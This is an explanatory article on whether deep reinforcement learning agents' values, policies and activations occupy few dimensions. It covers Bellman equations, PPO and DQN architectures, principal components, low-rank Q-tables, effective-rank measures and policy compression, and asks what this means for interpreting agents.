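# Low-dimensional value and policy structure in deep reinforcement learning agents, and whether it helps to interpret them

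## What are value, policy and dimension in a deep reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network. Such agents play video games, control simulated robots and navigate mazes. For every observation, the network computes hundreds or thousands of internal numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody chose in advance. The output is much smaller, either an estimate of future reward or a choice among a few actions. Researchers have therefore asked whether a few combinations of activations largely determine that output, and whether finding them would help people understand the agent.

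### States, rewards and value

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a widely used textbook, describes an agent interacting in a loop with its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a state *s*, which describes its situation, and picks an action *a*. One step later, the environment returns a reward *r* and a new state. The reward is a single number, set by a rule that the designer chooses. For example, an agent might get +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, or −1 for every step it spends in a maze.

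The agent's goal is the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. This total is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward is multiplied by about 0.39, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 10. With γ = 0.99, that sum is 100, so the agent has reason to give distant rewards much more weight when it chooses actions.

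A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability π(a|s) of each action *a* in each state *s*. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in *s* and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action *a* in *s* and then follows its policy. V(s) is therefore the average of the action values in *s*, weighted by each action's probability under the policy. Both values satisfy Bellman equations. The equation for V states that the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

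A small example comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of the same textbook. The agent moves north, south, east or west on a board of 25 cells. Bumping into the edge costs 1 and leaves it where it was. Two cells in the top row are special. From the second cell, any action pays 10 and sends the agent to the bottom of that column. From the fourth, any action pays 5 and sends it two cells down. All other moves pay nothing. If the agent picks each direction a quarter of the time and γ is 0.9, the centre cell and the eight cells around it have these state values:

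```
 3.0   2.3   1.9
 0.7   0.7   0.4
−0.4  −0.4  −0.6
```

A step north from the centre cell gives no reward and leads to a cell with a value of 2.3, so its action value is 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07. The action values for east, south and west are 0.36, −0.36 and 0.63. The average of the four is 0.675, which rounds to the 0.7 in the grid. The special cell that gives a reward of 10 has a value of only 8.8, because it moves the agent to a cell beside the bottom edge with a value of −1.3, and 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) = 8.83.

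North is clearly the best move from the centre, but the agent goes north only one time in four because its policy doesn't use its values, which are correct. Whether an agent's values are related to its choices depends on how the agent works.

### Two designs of agent

A table of 25 numbers covers the grid, but a video game has too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network computes the values or the policy from what the agent observes. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats value-based and policy-based methods in separate chapters. Work on low-dimensional structure often uses one particular design from each family.

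The value-based design is the deep Q-network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven Atari 2600 games. The network takes in the screen and outputs an action value for each of the 4 to 18 actions available in the game. The agent takes the action with the highest value, but during training it sometimes acts at random to explore. After each action *a* that takes the agent from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, the training procedure adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). This is the Bellman relation from the grid, with the best next action in place of the average over actions.

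During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings would work across games. The network's values therefore estimate discounted counts of scoring events rather than expected points.

In an actor-critic agent, the actor represents the policy by outputting action probabilities, and the critic outputs an estimate of the value V(s). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common way to train these agents. The agent plays for a stretch of steps, and the algorithm then computes an advantage for each step. In the simplest version, the advantage is the sum of the discounted rewards that followed, plus the discounted value estimate at the end of the stretch, minus the value estimate at that step. Training makes the chosen action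 more likely if the advantage is positive, meaning that things went better than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round.

The critic shapes the policy during training but has no part in choosing actions afterwards, so a trained PPO agent would play exactly the same without its value output. A deep Q-network, however, needs its value outputs to choose actions.

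The actor and the critic can be two networks or one. Schulman and colleagues shared no parameters between them in their simulated robotics comparisons. For tasks with image input, *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning (2022)* describes joint training with shared parameters as the usual practice. Sharing lets what the network learns for one objective help the other, but it makes optimization harder because the two objectives push the encoder's parameters by different amounts and in different directions. The choice matters for questions about dimension because only a shared encoder gives a single set of features in which to compare what value depends on with what the policy depends on.

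### One observation, from screen to action

The annotated program *PPO Experiment with Atari Breakout* gives realistic sizes for a shared network. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the observation consists of four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, turn this into 64 maps of 7 × 7, or 3,136 numbers. One more layer combines these into 512 numbers. These four layers form the encoder, and its 512 outputs are the feature vector, *z*.

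The network then passes the 512 features to two heads. The policy head turns them into 4 scores, one per action, and the value head turns them into 1 number. To compute each output, a head multiplies every feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant (w·z + b). To get probabilities from the four scores, the agent raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, and the agent draws its action from these. A deep Q-network of the same size would have no value head. Its four outputs would be action values, and the agent would choose the action with the highest value.

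At the start of training, the policy's scores for the actions are close to equal. The standard PPO code sets the policy head's initial weights at a scale of 0.01, compared with 1 for the value head (*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, ICLR Blog Track, 2022). Any strong preference among actions in the trained agent therefore comes from training.

### Directions, subspaces and curves

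The 512 features can serve as coordinates, making each observation a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a particular mix of features. Projecting a point onto a direction means multiplying each feature by its weight in the mix and adding the products, which gives the point's position along that direction. The value head in the Breakout network computes one such projection, then scales it and adds a constant, so its output depends on *z* only through a single direction.

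The two heads together have five outputs, so they depend on at most five directions in *z*. Any change to *z* at right angles to all five leaves every output unchanged. This limit follows from the size of the last layer, so it holds even for an untrained network. It no longer applies when the heads have hidden layers of their own, as they do in many robot-control agents. It is harder to determine how many independent quantities the encoder must represent to produce those outputs.

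A subspace is the set of points that can be reached from the origin by moving along a few chosen directions. A line through the origin has dimension one, and a plane through the origin has dimension two. A subspace of dimension *k* can be described by a matrix B whose columns are *k* directions of length one, all at right angles to one another. Then h = Bᵀz gives the *k* coordinates of the projection of *z* onto that subspace and discards the part of *z* outside it. In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) place a fixed B between the agent's encoder and its heads. This step is called a bottleneck because the heads receive only *k* numbers instead of several hundred.

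The dimension of an agent's activations can mean two things, because activations need not fill the subspace they lie in. It can mean the dimension of the curve or surface they form, called a manifold, which may be curved, or the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains them. A circle drawn around the origin on a sheet of paper is one-dimensional in the first sense, since one angle locates any point on it, but two-dimensional in the second, since no straight line contains it. Both numbers stay the same if the sheet lies inside a 512-dimensional space. An encoder that represents a robot's compass heading might well arrange its activations in a circle, since a heading of 359 degrees is close to a heading of 0. A curve that twists more can span many more dimensions. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t) depend on only one number, *t*, but span six dimensions.

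### Principal components

To find the directions along which an agent's features vary, researchers record the feature vectors for many observations and stack them as the rows of a table X, with N rows and 512 columns. They subtract each column's average and apply the singular value decomposition, which factors any table of numbers into three parts:

X = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components, which are orthogonal directions in feature space. Σ holds one singular value σ for each direction, in decreasing order, and U gives the position of each observation along these directions. A component's share of the total variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The first *k* components give the best *k*-dimensional approximation to the data in terms of squared distance.

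For example, principal component analysis can be applied to four observations of two features, with feature vectors (3, 4), (−3, −4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first principal component is the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the points' positions along it are 5, −5, 0 and 0. The second is (0.8, −0.6), with positions 0, 0, 1 and −1. The squared singular values are 50 and 2, so the first direction holds 96% of the variance, although both features vary a good deal. For points spread evenly around a circle, the two squared values would be equal, and they would not show that a single angle is enough to specify each point, however much data there was.

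A feature's variance also doesn't measure its importance to the policy. Suppose one feature swings between −10 and 10 as the background scrolls, and another moves between −0.1 and 0.1 depending on which side of the paddle the ball is. The background feature will dominate the first principal component. But if the policy head gives the background feature a weight of zero and the ball feature a weight of 100, the agent's actions depend entirely on the ball feature, which would be lost in a summary that kept only the highest-variance component.

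Structure among the leading components can also come from something other than the agent's training. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm, recorded the 64 features that fed the actor and critic heads, and plotted them along three principal components. In trained agents, observations with similar rewards lay close together. The same was true of a network with random weights when its input was a compressed code that a separate model had learned from the camera images. A random network that received the raw images did not show this pattern. The reward in this task rises as the gripper nears the object, so a code that preserved the layout of the scene could probably produce the pattern on its own. Attributing the pattern to training therefore requires comparing the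 trained agent with an untrained one.

### Four claims about few dimensions

The phrase "low-dimensional structure" covers four separate claims:

1. Few dimensions suffice: an agent could do the task as well if its heads received only a few numbers.
2. A trained agent uses few: left to itself, its feature vectors vary appreciably along only a few directions.
3. The few have a meaning that a person can state, such as "how far the ball is to the left of the paddle".
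4. The few cause behaviour: if they change and everything else stays fixed, the agent acts differently.

Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for another. When Todorov and Sabatelli put bottlenecks into agents for Atari games and simulated robots, performance returned to its usual level once the bottleneck width *k* passed a small threshold that varied with the task. This is evidence about how many dimensions suffice, but an agent trained without a bottleneck can spread the same information over hundreds of directions. To find out whether it does, one has to measure the effective rank of its own activations, for which there are several formulas. The result will also depend on which observations are included, because the opening seconds of a game are likely to vary in fewer ways than a whole match.

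A low-dimensional subspace does not necessarily have axes with a clear meaning. In small tasks, Todorov and Sabatelli could plot the bottleneck directly, and the agent's value estimate changed smoothly along a thin curved band of points. They still describe these manifolds as "largely uninterpretable", since the axes matched no recognizable factor of the environment. This is mathematically unsurprising, because rotating the *k* coordinates and applying the opposite rotation to the weights of the head leaves the agent's outputs identical. So even if the subspace as a whole may be a property of the agent, its individual axes are partly an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Finding an axis that can be named requires either an extra constraint or a search for directions that match a known quantity, which is what linear probes do.

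A direction can also have a clear meaning without affecting the agent's behavior. The features of a Breakout agent might track the score at the top of the screen because the encoder passes it along. If the heads don't use that direction, editing it will leave the agent's play unchanged. In an actor-critic agent, a direction may strongly affect the value head's output but have no effect on the policy head's. Correlations in recorded data cannot show whether a direction affects behavior, so researchers have to change the activations and observe what the agent does.

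### What interpreting an agent would take

An explanation of a decision should show why the agent took one action rather than another. In the Breakout network, the gap between the scores for "left" and "right" is exactly the sum of 512 contributions, one per feature, which is too many to interpret. If four directions accounted for the whole gap, the sum would have only four terms. A gap of 1.2 in favour of "left" might then consist of 1.5 from a direction that tracks the ball's position relative to the paddle and −0.3 from the other three combined. That would explain the decision, provided that the direction is labelled correctly and has the effect its weight implies.

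Prediction is a stricter test, because the description has to come before the behavior it describes. Someone who knows the four directions should be able to predict what the agent will do in a situation it has never met, and be right more often than someone who doesn't know them. A subspace that fits ordinary play perfectly can still fail this test, because an unfamiliar screen may change the feature vector along directions that hardly varied before.

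Changing behaviour on purpose means shifting the activations along a chosen direction and getting the intended effect while keeping the rest of the agent's skill intact. Someone can do this without understanding the direction. For example, they could find a vector by trial and error that makes the paddle drift left, without knowing what it represents or what else it will do when the ball speeds up.

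## Why expect value and policy to need few dimensions?

We can explain a Breakout agent's move briefly only if few directions in its activations matter. Researchers have several reasons to expect that few do, based on the number of outputs a network has, the table of action values for a task, the states an agent can reach, and the variety of behaviours a network can produce. Each reason has its own assumptions, and only the first is directly about activations.

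### Few outputs

The Breakout network's five outputs depend on at most five directions in the feature vector *z*, but the probabilities and the value depend on only four, because the policy uses only the differences between the action scores. Adding the same number *c* to all four scores multiplies every exponential by e^c, and this factor cancels when the agent divides by the sum:

e^(s₁+c) / (e^(s₁+c) + … + e^(s₄+c)) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₄))

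Scores of 7, 6, 5 and 5 therefore give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0.

Three gaps, such as those between each of the first three scores and the fourth, determine all four probabilities. The gap between scores 1 and 4 is (w₁ − w₄)·z plus a constant, so it depends on a single direction. The three gaps together depend on three directions, and the value depends on one more. At least 508 of the 512 dimensions therefore have no effect on the probabilities or the value. The number is higher if the four directions are linearly dependent, for example if the value's direction is a combination of the other three. In an Atari game with 18 actions, there are 17 gaps and one value, so 18 directions are enough and at least 494 dimensions have no effect.

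This argument does not limit how many dimensions earlier layers need. The encoder computes the 512 features from the 3,136 numbers in the layer below and replaces negative results with zero. For any one screen, a tiny change to those 3,136 numbers can affect the probabilities and the value through at most four directions. But a different screen switches different features on and off, which changes these directions. Over a whole game, they can cover much of the 3,136-dimensional space.

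The argument also does not apply to heads with hidden layers. For example, a value head with one hidden layer can compute |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z₅₁₂|, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). This output is a single number, but it depends on every direction in *z*.

Even with linear heads, the limit applies only to the feature dimensions the heads use. The features can vary in the other 508 dimensions without changing the training loss at that moment, so minimizing the loss does not directly remove this variation.

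### Tables of action values

If a task has finitely many states and actions, its action values fit in a table with one row per state and one column per action. The rank of the table is the smallest *k* for which

Q(s, a) = f₁(s)g₁(a) + f₂(s)g₂(a) + … + f_k(s)g_k(a)

Each term is a function of the state multiplied by a function of the action. In a table of rank 1, all rows are multiples of a single row, and in a table of rank 2, every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows.

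A low-rank value table takes less memory and less data to learn. Rozada, Tenorio and Marques (2021), in *Low-rank State-action Value-function Approximation*, trained an agent on FrozenLake, a small grid game with 16 states and 4 actions, so the full value table has 64 entries. At rank 2, the agent had to learn only (16 + 4) × 2 = 40 numbers, and it found the optimal solution in fewer episodes than ordinary Q-learning. The memory saving is modest because the table has only four columns. A table with 2,500 rows and 1,000 columns has 2.5 million entries, but at rank 7 it takes only 24,500 numbers.

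Large tables can come close to such a low rank. In *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used an artificial task with 1,000 states, 100 actions and γ = 0.95. Each state-action pair had a fixed next state and a fixed, randomly chosen reward. Starting from a random table, they applied the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settled. They defined the approximate rank as the fewest singular values whose squares make up 99% of the sum of all the squares. This rank fell quickly during the calculation and was low in the final table.

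A large constant shared by all the action values can also produce this result, which Yang and colleagues took as strong evidence that the task is intrinsically low-dimensional. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 actions available, an optimal agent can collect almost 1 at every step, so every state has a value near 20. Each action value is then about 19 plus that action's random reward. A table with the same number in every cell has rank 1, and it would account for more than 99.9% of the action values' sum of squares. The random rewards largely determine which action is best and have no low-rank structure, but their variation makes up less than 0.1% of the sum.

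Yang and colleagues' control tasks are better evidence because the researchers also checked the resulting policy. In one task, the agent applies a torque to keep a pendulum upright. They divided the pendulum's angle and angular speed into 50 values each and the torque into 1,000, which gives a table of 2,500 by 1,000. Its approximate rank was 7. They then hid part of the table, filled the gaps with a method that favours low rank, and let the agent act on the completed table. The agent balanced the pendulum essentially as well as before, so the low-rank table had kept the differences between actions that matter. The same check succeeded on three other control tasks, including Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. The Mountain Car table was the same size and had an approximate rank of 4.

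The pendulum's equations suggest why its rank is so low. The reward is a function of the action plus a function of the state, −0.1u² + exp(cos θ − 1), where *u* is the torque and θ the angle. The torque changes the next angular speed by 0.3*u*, which is at most 0.3 on a scale from −10 to 10. Where the value function is smooth, the value of the next state is therefore close to A(s) + B(s)u + C(s)u². Each term is a function of the state times a function of the action, so three terms give a good approximation, and sharper bends in the value function add a few more. The table's 1,000 columns are closely spaced values of a single torque. When Yang and colleagues made the grid finer, from 400 × 100 to 2,500 × 1,000 and then 10,000 × 4,000, the table grew a thousandfold but the approximate rank rose only from 4 to 7 to 8.

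In Atari games, actions are joystick moves and button presses, which don't lie on a smooth scale, and the full table of values for every state and action is too large to compute. Yang and colleagues therefore trained deep Q-networks on four games with 18 actions, drew 32 states at random, and computed the approximate rank of the 32 × 18 table of predicted values. They repeated this 10,000 times per game, and the rank was usually around 3 or less. They classed 43 of the 57 Atari games as low-rank. Seaquest, a submarine game, was an exception, with a rank of about 10.

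The rank of an Atari table cannot exceed the number of actions, so a rank of 3 is low compared with 18 actions, not with the number of possible screens. In Pong, which has six actions, the rank could not exceed 6 whatever the network had learned. The problem with the artificial task may also arise here. If the actions available in a state usually have similar values, the state's overall value will dominate the table, and a rank of 3 will be weak evidence of how many dimensions are needed to choose an action.

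Yang and colleagues also tested low rank indirectly, by making the tables of training targets closer to low rank while the agent learned. This improved scores in Frostbite and Krull, where the approximate rank was about 2, and improved them slightly in Alien, where it was about 5, but lowered them slightly in Seaquest. One would expect this pattern if low rank were a real property of some games and not others, although smoothing noisy targets could also help for other reasons.

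The approximate rank also depends on the formula used to compute it. *Uncertainty-aware Low-Rank Q-Matrix Estimation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds up the singular values themselves instead of their squares. Suppose a table has one singular value of 30 and nine of 1. The squares add up to 909, and the first contributes 900, or just over 99%, so Yang and colleagues' formula gives a rank of 1. The plain values add up to 39, and reaching 99% of that takes all ten, which gives a rank of 10.

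Theory gives conditions under which the table of action values must have low rank. Suppose the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* after action *a* is a sum of *d* terms of the form u(s, s′)w(a). In the Bellman equation, averaging over *s′* turns each u(s, s′) into a function of *s* alone, so the part of the table that comes from future rewards has rank at most *d*, and the whole table has rank at most *d* plus the rank of the reward table. *Matrix Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2023) contrasts this condition with the better-known "low-rank MDP" (Markov decision process), in which the terms have the form u(s′)w(s, a). In a low-rank MDP, the action values apart from the reward are still a weighted sum of *d* functions of the state-action pair, but the table can have any rank because each *w* can depend on *s* and *a* jointly.

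These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs a task that violates them, yet every near-optimal policy in it has a low-rank table. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a realistic game to check the conditions, so algorithms that exploit low rank usually assume it. *Tensor-Efficient High-Dimensional Q-learning* (2025) still assumes it, for tables with a separate axis for each component of the state and action.

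A policy can have a compact description of the same kind. In *Low-Rank Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2022) wrote action probabilities as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state and action, and kept only the *K* most important terms. They proved a bound on how much return the shortened policy can lose, and in classic control tasks it lost almost none. This compact description is of the policy as a function, regardless of which network computes it.

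### The states an agent can reach

Agents often observe more variables than they can control independently. A simulated robot's joints, for example, are attached to one another, and a few motors drive the whole body. The states the robot visits may therefore lie on a manifold with fewer dimensions than its sensor readings.

Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, proved a version of this idea. Let the state consist of d_s numbers and the action of d_a numbers. Their theorem applies to systems in which the state changes at the rate

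ds/dt = g(s) + h₁(s)a₁ + … + h_d(s)a_d, with d = d_a

The vector *g* is the drift, which is how the state would change with all motors off. Each *h* is the direction in which one motor pushes the state. The theorem concerns the states that a partly trained agent can reach from one starting state within a short time δ. These states concentrate around a manifold whose dimension *m* satisfies

m ≤ 2d_a + 1

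apart from an error of order δ³. The number of sensor readings, d_s, does not appear in the bound.

The proof expands the agent's path in powers of time. To first order, the motors can move the state along d_a directions. As the state moves, the directions in which the motors push it change slightly, and this second-order effect adds d_a more. The drift traces a curve, which adds 1. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 3 motors, the bound is 7, compared with 11 dimensions for the full state. For Mountain Car, which has one action, the bound is 3, which is no restriction because the state has only two dimensions.

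The proof requires a deterministic, smooth environment and a policy network with a single hidden layer whose width tends to infinity, trained in very small steps. The network must also be linearised, so that its output changes in proportion to the change in its weights, although it can still respond nonlinearly to the state. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm has access to the true action values, which a real agent has to estimate. To test how much linearisation matters, Tiwari and colleagues trained both linearised and ordinary networks on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The returns matched throughout training only at widths above 2¹⁵ (about 33,000 units), whereas practical policies often have a few hundred.

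Tiwari and colleagues then trained agents with ordinary one-hidden-layer networks on four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and estimated the dimension of the states the trained agents visited. In all four tasks, the estimate was below 2d_a + 1 and far below the number of sensor readings. This agrees with the theorem but is only a loose test of it, because the theorem is about short paths from a single state, while the estimates used states from entire runs. A robot that has learned a regular gait passes through nearly the same states at every stride, which could by itself produce a low estimate.

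A more controlled test used a chain of 3 to 10 variables, in which the action pushes the last variable and each variable drives the one before it. A controller that can vary its push freely over time can steer this system to any state. Tiwari and colleagues drew 1,000 random policies from the linearised family and recorded 500,000 states. The estimated dimension of these states stayed at or below 3, the bound for a single action, however long the chain was. Over a short time *t*, a push moves the last variable by an amount proportional to *t*, the one before it by an amount proportional to *t*², the next by an amount proportional to *t*³, and so on, so the variables furthest from the push hardly move. The states an agent visits can therefore have a lower estimated dimension than the set of states it could reach.

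### Few distinct behaviours

A policy network may have a hundred thousand parameters, but many settings of them produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the behaviour. Other settings produce different actions only in situations the agent never encounters. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, conjectured that the set of behaviours a network can produce has few dimensions, and that the number of dimensions depends more on the environment than on the size of the network.

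They tested this by compressing policies, without using any reward until the last step:

1. They generated 10,000 to 100,000 policy networks with random weights.
2. They computed each policy's actions in about 3,000 states and compared them with those of the 15 most similar policies. They kept the 10% that differed most from their neighbours.
3. They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. The input was a policy's full list of parameters, and the narrow layer held a code of 1 to 16 numbers. The rebuilt policy didn't need to have the same parameters. The training loss was the average squared difference between the actions of the original and rebuilt policies.
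4. They froze the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns a code into a policy. Given a task with rewards, they searched for a good policy by changing only the code. The search tried random codes near its current best guess and moved the guess towards those with higher returns.

Tenedini and colleagues measured how much performance was preserved after compression by comparing the best policy they could decode with the best in the training set. A score of 1 means the two are equally good, and 0 means the decoded policy is only as good as the worst in the training set. The table shows results for a Mountain Car task that rewards speed, with 50,000 initial policies.

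| Parameters in the policy | Code of 1 number | 2 numbers | 3 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 1,185 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 121,801 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

In the standard version of Mountain Car, which rewards reaching the top of the hill, a single number was enough for the largest network, a compression of 121,801 to 1. Harder behaviours needed more numbers. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, front flips scored 0.54 with 5 numbers, 0.74 with 8 and 1.20 with 16.

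The largest network did not need the longest code, which supports the conjecture that size matters little. But the comparison is with the best of a set of random networks, not with a fully trained agent, and the score measures only whether some code gives a good policy for each of a few tasks. A one-dimensional curve can wind through a high-dimensional space and pass close to several chosen points, so success with a one-number code doesn't show that the whole set of behaviours is one-dimensional. When a behaviour was rare in the training set, the decoder often failed to produce it. For this reason, the search never found a good policy in a task that rewards the car for staying high on the hill, although it converged faster than standard algorithms in seven of the eight tasks tested.

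Matching actions has another weakness. Two policies can choose almost the same action in every state and still reach very different states, because small errors build up. A slightly different push can make Hopper fall over, after which it visits none of the states that the original policy would have reached. In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training the autoencoder to preserve the distribution of states that a group of policies visits, using codes of 1 to 8 numbers. They first generated 50,000 policies with 1,218 to 1,638 parameters, depending on the environment, and kept the 5% that contributed most to the variety of states visited.

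In Mountain Car and Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm, the new loss gave returns similar to those from matching actions. In Hopper, the search over action-matched codes collapsed, while the search over the new codes found policies competitive with standard algorithms. When the task was to hop backwards, it found policies with higher returns than any in the training set. However, the new loss compares groups of policies, so it doesn't require each policy's code to reconstruct that same policy. The results therefore support the claim that a few numbers can index many useful behaviours more strongly than the claim that they can describe any given policy.

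### Few directions of change during training

The parameters of a single agent also seem to change along few directions as it learns. In *The Ladder in Chaos*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on simulated robots with two actor-critic algorithms, saved the policy parameters at regular intervals, and used the singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change.

The first few directions dominated. For each direction, Tang and colleagues divided the total distance the policy travelled by its net change from start to finish. In a walking task, this ratio was 1.00 for the first direction and 1.03 for the second, so the policy moved along them almost without turning back. For the third, the ratio was 1,048. Along most of the minor directions, the policy mainly swung back and forth, generally faster in the less important ones.

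This pattern alone is weak evidence that learning is confined to a small subspace, because a random walk in a space of very many dimensions looks much the same. The walk's first principal component holds about 61% of the variance and changes steadily in one direction, and each later component oscillates faster than the one before. Tang and colleagues' reconstructions are more informative. They rebuilt policies of more than 100,000 parameters from at most 128 of the directions and recovered the original performance, which often improved with 64 or fewer.

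They also changed training by repeatedly cancelling movement in the minor directions and extending it along the first two. The average best score of TD3, one of the two algorithms, rose from 3,406 to 4,385 on a simulated walker but only from 3,394 to 3,420 on Hopper. Much of the movement in minor directions is therefore unnecessary. However, the directions are specific to one training run, and the method finds them only from the path the agent has already taken.

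### Why activations can still have many dimensions

A short code for a policy describes how it differs from other policies, while the dimension of its activations describes how they vary across observations, so a policy with a short code can still have high-dimensional activations. A single number may select the largest Mountain Car network from a family of networks, but that network still computes 300 activations in its last hidden layer for every state, and the autoencoder's loss does not limit how these vary. Likewise, an agent whose parameters move along a straight line during training can have features that fill all 512 dimensions at every point on the line.

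The rank of a table of action values sets a minimum for the dimension of the features but no maximum. With a linear head, the table is the table of features multiplied by the head's weights, plus a constant for each action. If the action values have rank 5, the features must vary along at least four directions, because the constants can supply at most one. But the features can also vary by any amount in directions orthogonal to the head's weights without changing the action values. Todorov and Sabatelli's proof that a narrow bottleneck need not harm an agent avoids this problem by assuming that the optimal value is already a linear function of the encoder's features.

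Reachable states place a stronger limit on activations, but only on the dimension of the manifold they form. If the states form an *m*-dimensional manifold and the encoder is smooth, the features cannot form a manifold of more than *m* dimensions. They can still span a much larger subspace, like the earlier curve that depends on one angle *t* but spans six dimensions. Continuing its pattern up to cos 256*t* and sin 256*t* gives 512 features. If all angles are equally common, every principal component then holds exactly 1/512 of the variance, about 0.2%, and no smaller subspace contains the curve.

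Such an arrangement can even be useful, because a linear head can compute a complicated function of the angle from these features but only a simple wave from cos *t* and sin *t*. Tiwari and colleagues used similar reasoning to design networks that exploit their theorem. They assumed that the states lie near many small manifolds and gave each manifold its own directions in the features. This requires a layer at least as wide as the sum of the manifolds' dimensions, and they used 1,024 units.

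## How many dimensions do trained agents use?

An encoder's features can vary in directions that its heads don't use, so researchers have to measure how many dimensions the features occupy. Their counts range from 1 to more than 100 for feature vectors of 256 or 512 numbers. The count is not informative for agents with an imposed bottleneck, such as those of Todorov and Sabatelli, because the bottleneck caps it.

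### Four ways to count

Each method starts from the singular values of the feature table, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … In a trained network, few of these are exactly zero, so the ordinary rank would count directions that hardly matter. Four common measures discount the small singular values in different ways. Here they are for the singular values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rank (srank), δ = 0.01 | smallest *k* for which σ₁ + … + σ_k is at least (1 − δ) of the sum of all σ | 5 |
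| Threshold rank, δ = 0.1 | same, with a looser threshold | 4 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all σ | 3.7 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴ | 1.7 |
| Components holding 99% of variance | smallest *k* for which σ₁² + … + σ_k² is at least 99% of the sum of all σ² | 5 |

The five values add up to 16, and the first four add up to 15, or 94%, which is enough for δ = 0.1 but not for δ = 0.01. The shares pᵢ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Their entropy is 1.30, and e^1.30 is about 3.7. If *k* singular values were equal and the rest zero, this result would be exactly *k*. The participation ratio uses the squares of the values, which are 64, 16, 4, 1 and 1. It is only 86²/4,370, or about 1.7, because the first square makes up 74% of the sum of the squares. The count for 99% of variance uses the same squares but is 5, because the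 first four make up only 98.8% of that sum.

This agent can be called two-dimensional or five-dimensional, depending on which standard formula is used. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) track the threshold rank, the entropy-based rank and the participation ratio rather than choosing one. They measure all three at the encoder and at the later layer that feeds the heads, to locate where any dimensions are lost.

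Subtracting the average feature vector first also changes the result. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so their features have a positive average that can be much larger than the variation around it. If the average adds a sixth direction with a singular value of 100 to the example, the entropy-based rank drops from 3.7 to 1.8, although the features vary exactly as before. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) subtracts the average before computing the rank of 512 actor features over 1,024 states, while the usual formula for the threshold rank omits this step.

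The choice of states matters just as much. When McInroe and colleagues plotted the activations of their robot-arm policies along three principal components, they used observations from three successful episodes of at most 40 actions each. This gives at most 120 points for 64 features, and the points lie along three paths that all end with the gripper lifting the object. Three components may well give an orderly picture of such data, but the plot can't show how many dimensions the policy would use in failed attempts or unfamiliar positions. McInroe and colleagues also repeated the test of untrained networks with four ways of drawing the random weights. The ordering by reward appeared each time, which supports the view that the compressed input produced it.

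### Falling rank and bootstrapping

Much of the interest in feature rank began with *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020). They trained deep Q-networks offline, meaning only on a fixed set of recorded play, and computed the threshold rank with δ = 0.01. The rank fell after an initial period of learning. On Atari games, it often ended between 20 and 100 for 512 features, and scores generally fell with it. Kumar and colleagues named the effect implicit under-parameterization, because a large network comes to behave like a small one although nobody has restricted it. The steep fall in rank is now called rank collapse.

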